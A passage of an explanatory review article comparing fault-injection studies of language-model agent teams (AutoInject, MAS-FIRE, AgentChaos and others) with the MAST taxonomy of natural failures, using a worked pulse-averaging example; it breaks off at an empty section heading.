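# Do Injected Faults Resemble the Errors That Language-Model Agent Teams Make on Their Own?

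## What is being compared, and what would count as resemblance?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to take actions such as running code, searching files or calling other software. Developers often combine several agents into a team, give each one a role and let them exchange messages until they have finished a task. Researchers use two methods to study how these teams fail. Some plant artificial errors in a team's messages, roles or tools and measure how well the team copes, which is called fault injection. Others read the records of runs in which nothing was planted and sort what went wrong into kinds. Planted errors stand in for the errors that teams make on their own, and how far they can be trusted to do so depends partly on what the two have in common.

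### A team of three agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as having a prompt that sets its starting state, a running conversation that holds its current state, and the ability to act on its surroundings, for instance through tools. A multi-agent system, or agent team, is a group of agents designed to interact. The trace of a run is the full record of its messages, tool calls and results.

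Suppose a user asks a team with a planner, a coder and a tester for a program that reads a month of daily pulse readings from a fitness watch and prints the average, leaving out the days marked 0, when the wearer had taken the watch off. The planner turns the request into instructions, the coder writes the program from them, and the tester uses the same instructions to decide whether the program is ready. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests six teams, one of which has a similar structure, with an analyser, a coder and a tester.

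In one run the planner passes on the whole request and the coder writes a correct program. Before the coder's message reaches the tester, an experimenter changes a line so that the program divides the total by one more than the number of days the watch was worn. If the wearer had a steady pulse of 60 on 27 days and took the watch off on three, the program prints 57.9. The changed line is an injected fault, which is an error that an experimenter deliberately puts into a run.

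In another run, nobody interferes. The planner forgets to mention the zeros, and the coder averages all 30 entries. The tester runs the program, sees a number and no error message, and approves it. The user gets 54. This is a natural error, and similar ones appear in real traces. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program from ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company. The program passed checks such as whether the code compiled, but the team had never checked it against the rules of chess, and it was unusable. On another task, the user asked ChatDev for a word game without a fixed word list, and the team delivered one with a fixed list.

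The terms "fault" and "error" come from earlier work on dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as a departure from correct service, an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. In the first run of the pulse program, all three are clear: the fault is the experimenter's edit, the error is the wrong line, and the failure is the wrong average. In the second run, the trace contains the error, an incomplete plan, but the fault could lie in the model, the planner's prompt or the design of the team, and a reader can only hypothesize which. Both runs concern accidents or imitations of accidents. Avižienis and colleagues call an agent or intruder that sets out to deceive the team a malicious fault, which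 is a separate subject.

### Why researchers plant faults

Natural failures are hard to study. To build MAST, a taxonomy of the ways agent teams fail, six experts working with Cemri and colleagues examined 150 traces that averaged over 15,000 lines each, and every expert spent more than 20 hours on the job. Three annotators later needed about ten hours just to settle their disagreements over 15 traces. Even after this work, the cause of a failure may be unclear. An agent may lack a piece of information because another agent withheld it, because it ignored the information, or because the information dropped out of its context, and these three causes can look alike. An agent can also fail without raising any error, and an early bad decision may have no visible consequence until many steps later (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who study faults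 in the messages between agents in *When Messages Go Wrong*, note that many of these faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for on a live system.

A planted fault has a known place and time. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), the experimenter specifies in a configuration the boundary where the fault enters (between an agent and its tool, say), the input or call that triggers it, and the change it makes. The correct account of what went wrong and where is therefore known before the run begins, but only for the planted fault, because the team can still make errors of its own in the same run. Injection also allows a controlled comparison. Zhou and colleagues send their undisturbed runs through the same machinery with the fault switched off, so the fault is the only planned difference between the two conditions.

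Fault injection comes from dependable computing, the engineering of machines that have to keep working when parts of them break. In *Fault injection for dependability validation*, Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990) injected physical faults into a prototype to check its fault-tolerance mechanisms. In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) explained that injection is useful because it makes errors occur sooner, so engineers can test those mechanisms on the inputs they exist to handle. Zhou and colleagues trace the method from there through distributed software and "chaos engineering", in which engineers inject controlled faults into production systems, to agent teams.

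### Five senses of resemblance

Injected and natural errors resemble each other in surface appearance if a person or trained classifier given only the text of the trace cannot tell which is which. *Aegis* (2025), for example, measures how far synthetic and real failure traces intermix when a program groups them by meaning. The wrong divisor in the pulse program would probably pass as natural, since coders make mistakes like that.

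Kind and frequency are properties of a set of errors, so comparing them means comparing which kinds of error occur, in what proportions, and at what points in the work. A test made up entirely of altered code lines would resemble natural errors poorly if most of those were forgotten requirements, even if each altered line was realistic. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of fault injection in the cloud software OpenStack, gives a longer list of what makes a fault representative: the change to the code, its location, the conditions that activate it, its context, and how the system then fails.

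Errors also differ in how easily an agent can notice them. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes faults that show the agent an error message, such as a tool timeout, from faults that the agent has to infer, such as a corrupted tool result that arrives without warning. Both errors in the pulse program are quiet, because neither version crashes, but the forgotten zeros are harder to find than the wrong divisor. A tester that works out one average independently will catch the wrong divisor on any ordinary file. It will catch the forgotten zeros only if the file contains a zero, and the tester's instructions give it no reason to choose such a file.

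That points to dependence between agents' errors. Errors are correlated when several agents or steps make them together more often than they would if the errors were independent, typically because of a common cause such as the same underlying model or the same flawed instruction. The planner's omission reaches both the coder, who leaves out the exclusion, and the tester, who does not check for it. The experimenter's edit changes the coder's message but not the tester's instructions. Huang and colleagues make only one agent faulty at a time to keep the effects of different faults from interfering. This is a sensible way to isolate a cause, but it means their injected faults do not start in two agents at once.

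Effect on the outcome is what finally reaches the user, and many errors never get that far. For programs, there is an exact way to compare effects. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults*, look at which tests each fault causes to fail. If *A* is the set of tests that fail under one fault and *B* the set that fail under another, their similarity, called the Ochiai coefficient, is

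|*A* ∩ *B*| / √(|*A*| × |*B*|)

The coefficient is 0 when two faults have no failing test in common and 1 when they fail exactly the same tests. Suppose the pulse program is tested on three files: a month with no zeros, a month with one zero and a month with three. The wrong divisor causes failures on all three files and the planner's omission causes failures on the last two. They share two failures, so the coefficient is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

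Suppose the experimenter instead deletes the line that skips the zeros. The resulting program can match the one from the natural run exactly. The same tests fail, the coefficient is 1, and if nobody notices the error, the user gets 54 in both runs. But in the injected run the planner's instructions still mention the zeros, so a tester that compares the program with its instructions will find the discrepancy. In the natural run the same comparison finds nothing, because the program matches the instructions and neither matches what the user wanted. The two errors look the same in the code and have the same effect if uncorrected, but they differ in kind, ease of detection and dependence.

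Faults can also behave the same when their code looks different. Ojdanic and colleagues describe a real bug in which developers had left out a check for a missing value. A simple tool kept the check but replaced its condition with "true", which produced the same behaviour, although the two pieces of code scored only 0.48 out of 1 on a standard measure of textual overlap.

### Resemblance and predictive validity

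Someone choosing between two team designs may need only a test that predicts how well each team will handle its own errors. The degree to which a test does so is its predictive validity. A test can have predictive validity even if its planted errors don't closely resemble natural ones.

Software testing has the longest experience of comparing injected faults with real ones. Researchers there judge a set of tests by seeding a program with "mutants", tiny mechanical changes such as swapping one arithmetic operator for another, and counting how many the tests catch. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 230,000 mutants and 357 real faults from five Java programs. Most real bugs are messier than mutants, but the paper found that tests which catch more mutants also tend to catch more real faults, even after allowing for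 how much of the code the tests run. Of the real faults, 73% were coupled to common kinds of mutant, meaning roughly that tests able to catch those mutants also catch the real fault. Another 10% required new or stronger kinds of mutant. The remaining 17% had no such link, so a set of tests could do very well on mutants and still miss them.

Faults that look realistic may not behave like real ones. Ojdanic and colleagues compared tools including DeepMutation, which had learned from about 787,000 real bug fixes to produce faults like those developers make, and PiTest, which applies simple fixed edits. DeepMutation's faults reproduced the behaviour of 9.76% of the real faults in a standard collection, while PiTest's reproduced 65.11%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepMutation, which made far fewer faults and so had fewer chances of a match, but its faults were also easier to catch.

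It is uncertain how much of this carries over to agent teams, because an agent reads an error and responds to it, unlike a set of tests. For example, team A might recover from 90% of altered code lines and 20% of forgotten requirements, while team B recovers from 70% and 60%. An experiment that injects only altered lines would rank A higher. But if four in five natural errors are forgotten requirements and the rest are altered lines, A recovers from 34% of its natural errors (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) and B from 62%. The experiment would then rank the teams wrongly even if every altered line were realistic. If A were better than B at both kinds, any mixture of the two would rank them correctly, however unrealistic the mixture. An unrepresentative test is therefore safe for ranking when teams that recover better from one kind of error also recover better from the others.

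In work on fault-tolerant hardware, Arlat, Costes and colleagues stress that fault injection measures a conditional probability, the chance that a system copes given that a certain fault has occurred. Estimating overall dependability also requires the rates at which faults actually occur. To limit bias, they recommend choosing the injected faults by statistical sampling from those expected in operation. Doing this for an agent team requires already knowing something about the errors it makes on its own.

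Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, directly compare planted and real faults, but for single agents that look for the causes of faults in data pipelines, not for teams that make the errors themselves. In their first comparison, the planted faults and the real incidents had no kind of fault in common. The total variation distance between them, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions, was therefore 1, the maximum. Three OpenAI models still ranked in the same order on both sets, finding the cause in 43%, 19% and 11% of the planted cases and in 70%, 45% and 10% of the real ones. With only three models, the orders would match by chance one time in six.

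In a second comparison, with 40 real incidents and three newer models, the models again ranked in the same order on planted faults and real incidents, but their scores differed widely between the two. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 69% on planted faults to 97% on real incidents, DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 41% to 5%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 20% to zero. Models that differ this much in general ability might rank in the same order on almost any diagnostic task. A harder test would compare two teams that run on the same model and differ only in their organisation. The planted faults were enough to identify the best of the three models, but someone who used them to decide whether DeepSeek V4 Flash could do the job would have expected about eight times its actual success rate on real incidents.

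## How are faults injected into agent teams?

An injection protocol specifies which fault an experimenter plants, where, how, and how often. Some protocols alter the messages that agents send each other. Others alter an agent's role description, the task that the whole team reads, or the replies from models and tools. Most protocols put the fault in one place at a time, which affects the results.

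### AutoInject

Huang and colleagues devised AutoInject, a program that corrupts messages while a team is working. The experimenter picks one agent to be faulty and sets two rates. Pₘ is the probability that AutoInject corrupts each message from that agent, and Pₑ is the share of lines or sentences it corrupts within a corrupted message. The experimenter also chooses between semantic and syntactic errors. By default, Pₘ is 1.0, Pₑ is 0.2 and the errors are semantic.

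During the run, the faulty agent writes its message as usual, and AutoInject intercepts it before any other agent reads it. If the message is randomly selected, a language model (GPT-3.5 in these experiments) receives a description of the task, the type of error and a line from the message, and writes a faulty line to replace it. AutoInject repeats this until the required share of lines has changed, then passes the message to its recipient without any warning.

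In code, a syntactic error is a line that breaks the programming language's grammar, for example by missing a colon or bracket. A semantic error is a valid line that gives the wrong result. The other tasks have one kind of error each. In a maths solution, the model changes the reasoning or the calculation. In a translation, it loses the meaning or picks bizarre words. In a comparison of two texts, it reverses what the sentence claims.

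Suppose the coder on the team that writes the pulse program sends five messages during a run, each with a 20-line version of the program. At the default settings, AutoInject corrupts all five versions and changes four lines in each (0.2 × 20), which makes 20 bad lines out of 100. With Pₘ at 0.4, it would corrupt two of the five versions on average, for eight bad lines in total, and about 8% of runs would contain no fault at all (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). One of the changed lines might be the division by one day too many. But under the default settings, the same version would have three other bad lines, and if the tester noticed them and asked for a repair, AutoInject would corrupt the repaired version too. The tester would never receive a clean program, however well the coder worked. The default settings therefore model an agent that is wrong every time, which is a much harsher condition than an occasional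 mistake.

Huang and colleagues sorted 80 of the errors that AutoInject had put into code. Of these, 23 were mistakes in indexing or ranges (such as starting a loop at 1 instead of 0), 20 were in calculations and 12 were in logic. The rest involved formatting, starting values, endless loops and function calls. All of these are slips in writing code. A requirement that the planner failed to pass on, such as the one about zeros in the pulse readings, would not fit any of the categories.

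The same paper has a second method, AutoTransform, which rewrites an agent's role description so that the agent produces subtle errors by itself. This method gives much less control. When the researchers told a GPT-3.5 agent to put syntax errors in 20% of its lines, it put them in 1.6% on average.

### What AutoInject found about team structure

Huang and colleagues tried both methods on six existing teams with three structures. In the linear teams, MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, each agent passes its work to the next. In the flat teams, Camel and SPP, the agents all talk to each other as equals. In the hierarchical teams, MAD and AgentVerse, one agent sits above the others and judges their work. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 maths questions with hidden traps, 100 Chinese sentences to translate and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o at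 temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random. The single faulty agent was usually the one that did the main work, such as the coder.

Scores run from 0 to 100, and the drops below are averages over the tasks.

| Points lost | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInject, GPT-3.5 | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| AutoInject, GPT-4o | 23.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| AutoTransform, GPT-3.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
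| AutoTransform, GPT-4o | 37.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| Average | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchical teams to the agent at the top, which sees several attempts at the same job and can choose a sound one over the corrupted one. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of structure, because each team also had its own prompts and roles. In addition, Self-collaboration and SPP were tested only on the programming task, so on the other three tasks the linear score comes only from MetaGPT and the flat score only from Camel.

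These results also come from models that are now long out of date. In a repeat of the test on Llama 3.1 70B, a somewhat later model, hierarchical teams again lost the fewest points under AutoInject (20.5), but flat teams now lost more than linear ones (40.2 against 35.1). The more recent studies below still find that structure matters a great deal, but they disagree on which structure is best.

The size of the drop also depends on how much AutoInject corrupts. On the programming task with GPT-3.5, the six teams solved an average of 64.7% of problems without injected faults. With Pₑ at 0.2, they solved 60.6% when AutoInject corrupted a fifth of the faulty agent's messages, 47.5% when it corrupted three fifths and 39.2% when it corrupted all of them. When it corrupted three fifths of the lines in every message, they solved 22.8%. The researchers chose these rates to cover a range, and the experiment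 doesn't show which of them, if any, is close to the rate at which a real coder makes errors. The 23.7-point drop for linear teams therefore applies only to the error rates used to produce it.

The type of error had a less consistent effect. Teams scored 39.2% with semantic errors and 47.8% with syntactic ones, but two of the six teams, SPP and AgentVerse, did worse with syntactic errors. In a few settings, injected errors raised a team's score. The task made a larger difference. Averaged over both methods and both models, teams lost 22.6 points on programming and 4.7 on translation.

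Huang and colleagues also varied which agent was at fault. With AutoTransform, MetaGPT solved 26.8% of the programming problems when the coder was faulty and 22.0% when the product manager was. Camel similarly did worse when the fault was in the agent that gives instructions than when it was in the agent that carries them out. In one follow-up, they used AutoInject on two agents of AgentVerse at once. Accuracy on the maths questions fell from 28% to 20% with a faulty solver, to 14% with a faulty solver and critic, and to 12% with a faulty solver and planner. Two faulty agents therefore did more damage than one. Huang and colleagues take the results as evidence that planners matter most, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the difference between 14% and 12% is one question out of 50.

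### Fifteen faults within and between agents

AutoInject always corrupts what an agent has written. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of failure, with 15 fault types derived from a review of earlier evaluations and failure studies. Eight arise within one agent: unworkable plans, loss of important information, forgotten history, an overfull context, invented facts, and three mistakes in using tools. Seven arise between agents, including overlapping roles, contradictory instructions, and message loops.

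They inject these faults in three ways. To create faults in roles or instructions, they edit a prompt before the work starts. For most faults within an agent, they intercept its output and change it, as AutoInject does. Another model, GPT-5-mini, makes the changes that require understanding the text, while a simple program can delete old messages or break the format of a tool call. For communication faults, they leave the text of messages unchanged but send them to the wrong agent, back to the sender, or repeatedly.

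One of the 15 faults, "critical information loss", is close to the natural error in the pulse program. The experimenter removes an essential constraint from a plan before other agents receive it. In the planner's message, this could be the sentence about leaving out the zeros. The coder and the tester would then both lack that instruction, much as they do when the planner forgets it. But with the injected fault, the planner did write the sentence and may still have it in its own history.

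Jia and colleagues tested MetaGPT on programming, Table-Critic on 400 questions about tables, and Camel on 251 shopping tasks, with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying models. Their main measure is a robustness score: of the tasks a team solves without a fault, the percentage it still solves with one. A team that solves 80 tasks without a fault and 60 of those with one scores 75%. This is a fairer comparison than the raw drop in points when teams start from very different levels, as they did here. With GPT-5 and no fault, MetaGPT solved 99% of its tasks and Camel solved 37.8%.

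The scores varied widely by fault and team. When plans were impossible to carry out, MetaGPT kept 43.8% of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 and 55.9% with GPT-5. Table-Critic, in which one agent judges each answer and can send it back for correction, kept more than 89%. When information was lost, Camel's successes fell by about a third and MetaGPT's by less than a tenth, because MetaGPT's agents can look up what is missing in a shared pool of messages. The researchers could inject duplicated and misdirected messages only into MetaGPT, where they did little harm because the software filters them out before an agent sees them.

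Corrupted instructions produced the worst results. MetaGPT kept at most 13.7% of its successes under these faults, and Table-Critic kept between 16.7% and 40.5%, but it is less clear what these scores measure. In one example, Jia and colleagues turn "Sort by revenue descending" into "Organize the data appropriately". A team that receives only the second version cannot know what the user wanted, so it has to guess or, if its design allows questions, ask. A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how well a team corrects errors when the information it needs is still available.

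A fault called "blind trust" raises a similar problem. The researchers told Table-Critic's judge to accept the other agent's answers without checking them, and then put errors into those answers. The team kept 70.6% of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5. GPT-5 followed the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often checked anyway, so the team did better when its model disobeyed a bad instruction. This result is useful for judging teams whose prompts may be badly written, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 is generally worse at catching errors. When the researchers planted invented facts in MetaGPT's messages and left the prompts alone, the team kept 45.3% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3.

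### Faults on the way from one agent to another

In October 2026 Zhou and colleagues published a much larger study of a narrower subject, the faults that occur while a message is travelling. They built three teams with AutoGen, a widely used framework for agent teams, and gave them 100 tasks from five collections, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. The teams ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and two sizes of Qwen.

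The experimenters can interfere at three points: when an agent requests an action, when a result comes back from a tool or website, and when a worker hands its evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. In the main experiment, they dropped action requests. At the handover of evidence, they dropped the message, delayed it past its deadline, replaced it with an old one, removed part of its content or changed its meaning. With an undisturbed condition and three repetitions of everything, the experiment had 18,900 runs. A program checked that each fault had taken effect by comparing what an agent sent with what arrived. In 318 of the 16,200 runs with a planned fault, the fault did not take effect, usually because the run ended too early. The researchers excluded those runs.

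Of the remaining 15,882 runs, 80.2% failed. This rate would be somewhat lower if only the final answer counted. On certain tasks, a run succeeds only if the expected evidence reaches the end of the chain, and Zhou and colleagues describe a run that gave the right answer but failed because three pieces of evidence were missing from a message.

Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with a fault, sequential teams in 3.3% and hierarchical teams in 3.2%. These structures differ from the ones Huang and colleagues gave the same names, which may explain why the result seems to contradict AutoInject. The flat team here is a sequential chain of planner, worker, verifier and decision-maker, with an extra line that takes the worker's evidence directly to the decision-maker. The injected fault affects the chain but not the extra line. The hierarchical team has a supervisor that delegates to a single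 worker and receives the worker's evidence by a single route.

The flat team's advantage came almost entirely from that extra line. When the experimenters dropped the worker's evidence, the flat team succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than the sequential one. When they interfered before the worker had any evidence to send, the difference was below one percentage point. In a small follow-up where the same corruption reached every route, the flat team failed in all 18 runs, as did the sequential team. Seen this way, the two studies agree quite well. The agent at the top of Huang and colleagues' hierarchical teams received other attempts at the task besides the corrupted one, and the decision-maker in Zhou and colleagues' flat team received an intact copy of the evidence. Both kinds of team did well because the fault was in one place, so good information still reached the agent that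 made the final choice.

Switching to another model made little difference compared with switching to the flat structure. On a matched set of runs, a different model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of the failures, and the flat structure rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. That is hardly surprising for faults of this kind, since a better model cannot read a message that never arrived. How a task used the damaged information did matter. Among flat teams, changing the meaning of the evidence ruined 99.6% of the shopping runs but only 3.1% of the software-repair runs, while removing part of the evidence ruined 53.0% of the shopping runs and all of the software-repair runs. A ranking of faults by severity on one kind of task may therefore be useless for another.

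### One agent or everyone at once

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, varied how many agents received the error directly. They used a language model to make a small, fluent change to a text. To create a factual error, the model had to change a concrete detail, such as a name, date or quantity. The researchers then either gave the altered text to one agent or put it in input that several agents shared. They tested six team structures and three Qwen models, mostly on HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles.

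Altering one agent's input lowered the teams' accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while altering the shared input lowered it by 16 to 27. In one team where all the agents were connected to each other, accuracy fell from 38% to 8%, while in a team that worked in rounds of feedback it fell only from 34% to 28%. Altering the shared input does more damage partly because more agents read the error, and partly because the agents that could have corrected it no longer have the correct version. An experimenter who corrupted only one agent would have seen a loss of a few points and might have concluded that these teams were robust.

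The same paper tries to predict how far an injected error will spread without observing the later agents in the run. For each agent *v*, the researchers compare runs with and without the fault on a set of practice questions and fit two matrices:

input difference = *A*ᵥ × (differences arriving from the source and from other agents)

output difference = *M*ᵥ × input difference

The matrix *A*ᵥ describes how strongly the altered text and altered messages change what the agent reads, and the matrix *M*ᵥ describes how much of that change carries over into what the agent writes. Another model scores the differences from 0 to 1 on four kinds of error. To predict the change in the final answer, the researchers multiply the matrices along each route through the team and add the products.

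With one kind of error, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose the request for the pulse program is altered by 0.5, only the coder reads it, and 0.8 of any change in the coder's input carries through to its output. The coder's program then differs by 0.4. If the program makes up half of what the tester reads, the tester's input differs by 0.2, and if 0.9 of that carries through, the final output differs by 0.18. If the tester also reads the altered request, as the other half of its input, its input differs by 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 and the final output by about 0.41, more than twice as much.

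On new questions, the predictions ranked the experimental conditions in nearly the right order by how far the error spread. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match in order, averaged 0.84, against 0.47 for a simpler method that predicts the final difference directly from the original one. This shows that measurements of single agents can help predict how errors spread through a whole team. The predictions do not give the probability that a task fails. The scores were also not fully blind, because the model that scored the differences had received information about the injected fault, with an instruction to ignore it as evidence.

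### Faults in the replies of models and tools

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) inject faults at a lower level. Their tool, AgentChaos, intercepts the replies an agent gets from its language model over the internet, without changing the agent's code. It can return a server error, a timeout or an empty reply, cut the reply off at 30% of its length, garble its characters, or put it in the wrong format. It can inject a fault once, on every call, on the first three calls, or with a 30% chance on each call. Including some combinations and variations of position, there are 65 settings.

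MapCoder, a team that works as a pipeline, lost the most. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 48.6 percentage points fewer programming problems on average than it did without faults, while a debating team, a conversational team and a team that revises its work over many rounds lost between 18 and 24 points. This agrees with the earlier findings about linear teams, which came from much older models. MapCoder lost the most with all four models tested, but the debating team lost the second most with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least with GPT-5.2. The project page reports these figures, yet describes the ranking of teams as identical across the four models. When every call had a fault, the differences between the teams largely disappeared, which again suggests that a good structure protects a team only while some of its parts still work.

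Faults can also come from the tools that agents use. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) tested single agents whose tools sometimes timed out, rejected requests, or returned incomplete or oddly formatted data. With faults in roughly 15 to 20% of tool calls, a simple agent lost 7.5 percentage points and an agent that reflects on its failures before trying again lost 10.0. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) presents a similar injector for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents an injector that can add faults to messages, model calls and tool calls, and that saves matching traces of runs with and without the faults.

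Real services do time out and cut replies short, so these faults may imitate a bad connection quite realistically. But they represent the planner's mistake in the pulse program poorly, because that mistake happened while every model and tool was working normally.

### Where the faults come from

Arlat, Costes and colleagues advised sampling faults from those expected in operation, but these protocols mostly do not. Huang and colleagues let a model invent the errors, and Yu and colleagues did the same within four broad families. Zhou and colleagues worked from communication standards and earlier research. Jia and colleagues drew on published studies of failures, so their list is probably the most closely tied to natural errors, but they tested each type separately and did not weight the types by how often they occur.

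| Protocol | What it changes | Who or what chooses the place | Agents affected directly at once | Comparison with natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInject, Huang and colleagues | Lines or sentences in messages | Experimenter picks the agent, chance picks the messages | One; two in a follow-up | None; they sorted 80 injected errors by kind |
| AutoTransform, Huang and colleagues | An agent's role description | Experimenter picks the agent, which then makes the errors | One; two in a follow-up | None |
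| MAS-FIRE, Jia and colleagues | Prompts, outputs, or the routes of messages | Experimenter, by type of fault | Often one; two under blind trust; all that read a corrupted task | None; fault types come from a literature review |
| Communication faults, Zhou and colleagues | Delivery or content of a message | Experimenter picks one of three points | Usually one recipient | None; fault types come from standards and earlier studies |
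| Error propagation, Yu and colleagues | A detail in the text that agents read | Experimenter picks one agent or the shared input | One, or all that read the shared input | None |
| AgentChaos | Replies from the language model | Experimenter picks a schedule; some schedules use chance | From one call to every call by every agent | None on the project page, which links each fault to a real type of API failure |
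| ReliabilityBench, Gupta | Replies from tools | Chance, at each tool call | One; the tests use single agents | Names a likely real cause for each type of fault |

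## What goes wrong when nobody injects anything?

To follow Arlat, Costes and colleagues' advice on sampling faults, an experimenter needs a record of what goes wrong in operation. For agent teams, many later studies start from MAST, the taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues built by reading traces. It names 14 kinds of failure, called modes, and gives a share for each. Those shares depend heavily on which teams, models and tasks were counted, and a common mode can do little harm, so the shares alone don't determine how often to inject each fault.

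### How Cemri and colleagues built MAST

The first 150 traces came from five systems. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate software companies, and HyperAgent repairs bugs in existing code. AG2 is a general framework, which the researchers used for maths problems. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs several agents that each operate one app, such as email or a music player.

The six experts who read these traces used grounded theory rather than a list of expected failures. In this research method, readers describe what they see in their own words, compare each description with earlier ones and group them into categories, until further material adds nothing new. Different people can interpret such categories differently, so three annotators labelled traces separately, five at a time, and discussed their disagreements. After each round, they reworded definitions or added, merged and removed failure modes.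 After three rounds, they reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88.

Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the proportion of decisions on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two annotators each report step repetition in one trace out of ten. If they assigned the label at random at that rate, they would agree on 82% of the traces (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both had left it off. If they agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

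The annotators who reached the high kappa of 0.88 had developed the definitions together and discussed their disagreements, so agreement on unfamiliar material is probably a better guide to how well the definitions work. Kappa was 0.79 when annotators applied the finished taxonomy to OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems that had not been used to develop it.

The full dataset has 1,642 traces, too many to read by hand, so OpenAI's o1 model labelled them. With some human-labelled examples in its prompt, o1 agreed with the experts on 94% of decisions in a test set (kappa 0.77). It found 77% of the modes that the experts had marked, and 83% of the modes it reported matched theirs. This is accurate enough to tell common modes from rare ones, but errors of this size could badly distort the figure for a mode that accounts for about 1% of the labels.

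### The fourteen modes

| Mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | | **44.2%** |
| Disobeying the task specification | The team breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| Step repetition | The team needlessly repeats a step it has already completed | 15.7% |
| Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and carries on from an earlier point | 2.8% |
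| Unrecognised completion | The agents do not realise that they should stop | 12.4% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **32.4%** |
| Conversation reset | A dialogue starts again for no good reason | 2.2% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent meets unclear or missing information and does not ask about it | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | The work drifts away from what the user asked for | 7.4% |
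| Information withholding | An agent has information that another agent needs and does not share it | 0.85% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what a colleague has told it | 1.9% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes a different one | 13.2% |
| **Task verification** | | **23.5%** |
| Premature termination | The team stops before it has finished | 6.2% |
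| No or incomplete verification | The team skips all or part of the checking | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | The team checks, but the check is unsound | 9.1% |

The three most common modes are step repetition, reasoning-action mismatch and unrecognised completion, which together make up about 41% of the total. Information withholding is the least common, at less than 1%. The shares add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all the labels o1 assigned. The proportion of traces containing each mode is higher, because one trace can have several labels.

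The category name "inter-agent misalignment" can be misleading, because the category's largest mode, reasoning-action mismatch, can occur in an agent working alone. Only two of its modes, information withholding and ignoring another agent's input, require a second agent by definition, and together they account for less than 3% of the labels.

The failures in the traces are often mundane. In one maths problem, the agents had to find the missing one of a pupil's nine quiz scores, given a mean of 70. They counted ten quizzes and answered 130 instead of 60, and no agent checked the count (incomplete verification). On another problem, one agent correctly replied that the question lacked the information needed to solve it, but its partner kept telling it to continue (unrecognised completion). In a HyperAgent trace, the agent assigned to find the relevant code also came up with a possible fix, which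 was not its job, but did not tell the planner about it. Cemri and colleagues label this as both disobeying a role and withholding information.

### One missing message

An AppWorld trace shows how a single omission can produce several labels. The supervisor holds the user's account details, and each app's agent has that app's documentation, so logging in takes knowledge from both. In this trace, the phone agent does not tell the supervisor what format the username must have, and the supervisor does not ask. The login fails each time the agents try it, and the team never completes the task.

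Cemri and colleagues use this trace to illustrate information withholding. But the supervisor's silence also fits the definition of failing to ask for clarification, and an annotator could reasonably label the repeated logins as step repetition. A tally of labels might then show three problems, even though one sentence from the phone agent would have prevented all of them.

Similarly, an annotator might label the planner's omission in the pulse program as information withholding, because the planner had read the instruction about zeros and did not pass it on, or as disobeying the task specification, because the finished program breaks a stated requirement. The second label is 14 times as common in MAST as the first. Some of that difference may be because a broken requirement is visible in the final product, while to find withheld information an annotator has to notice what a message lacks,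 somewhere in a trace of thousands of lines.

The 0.85% figure for withholding also depends on which systems were studied. In ChatDev, every role's prompt contains the customer's whole task, so a tester can read the original request even if another agent forgets part of it. AppWorld divides the information between agents, but it supplied only 30 of the 1,642 traces. Withholding is probably more common in teams whose agents depend on each other for information.

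### How the profile changes with the team and the model

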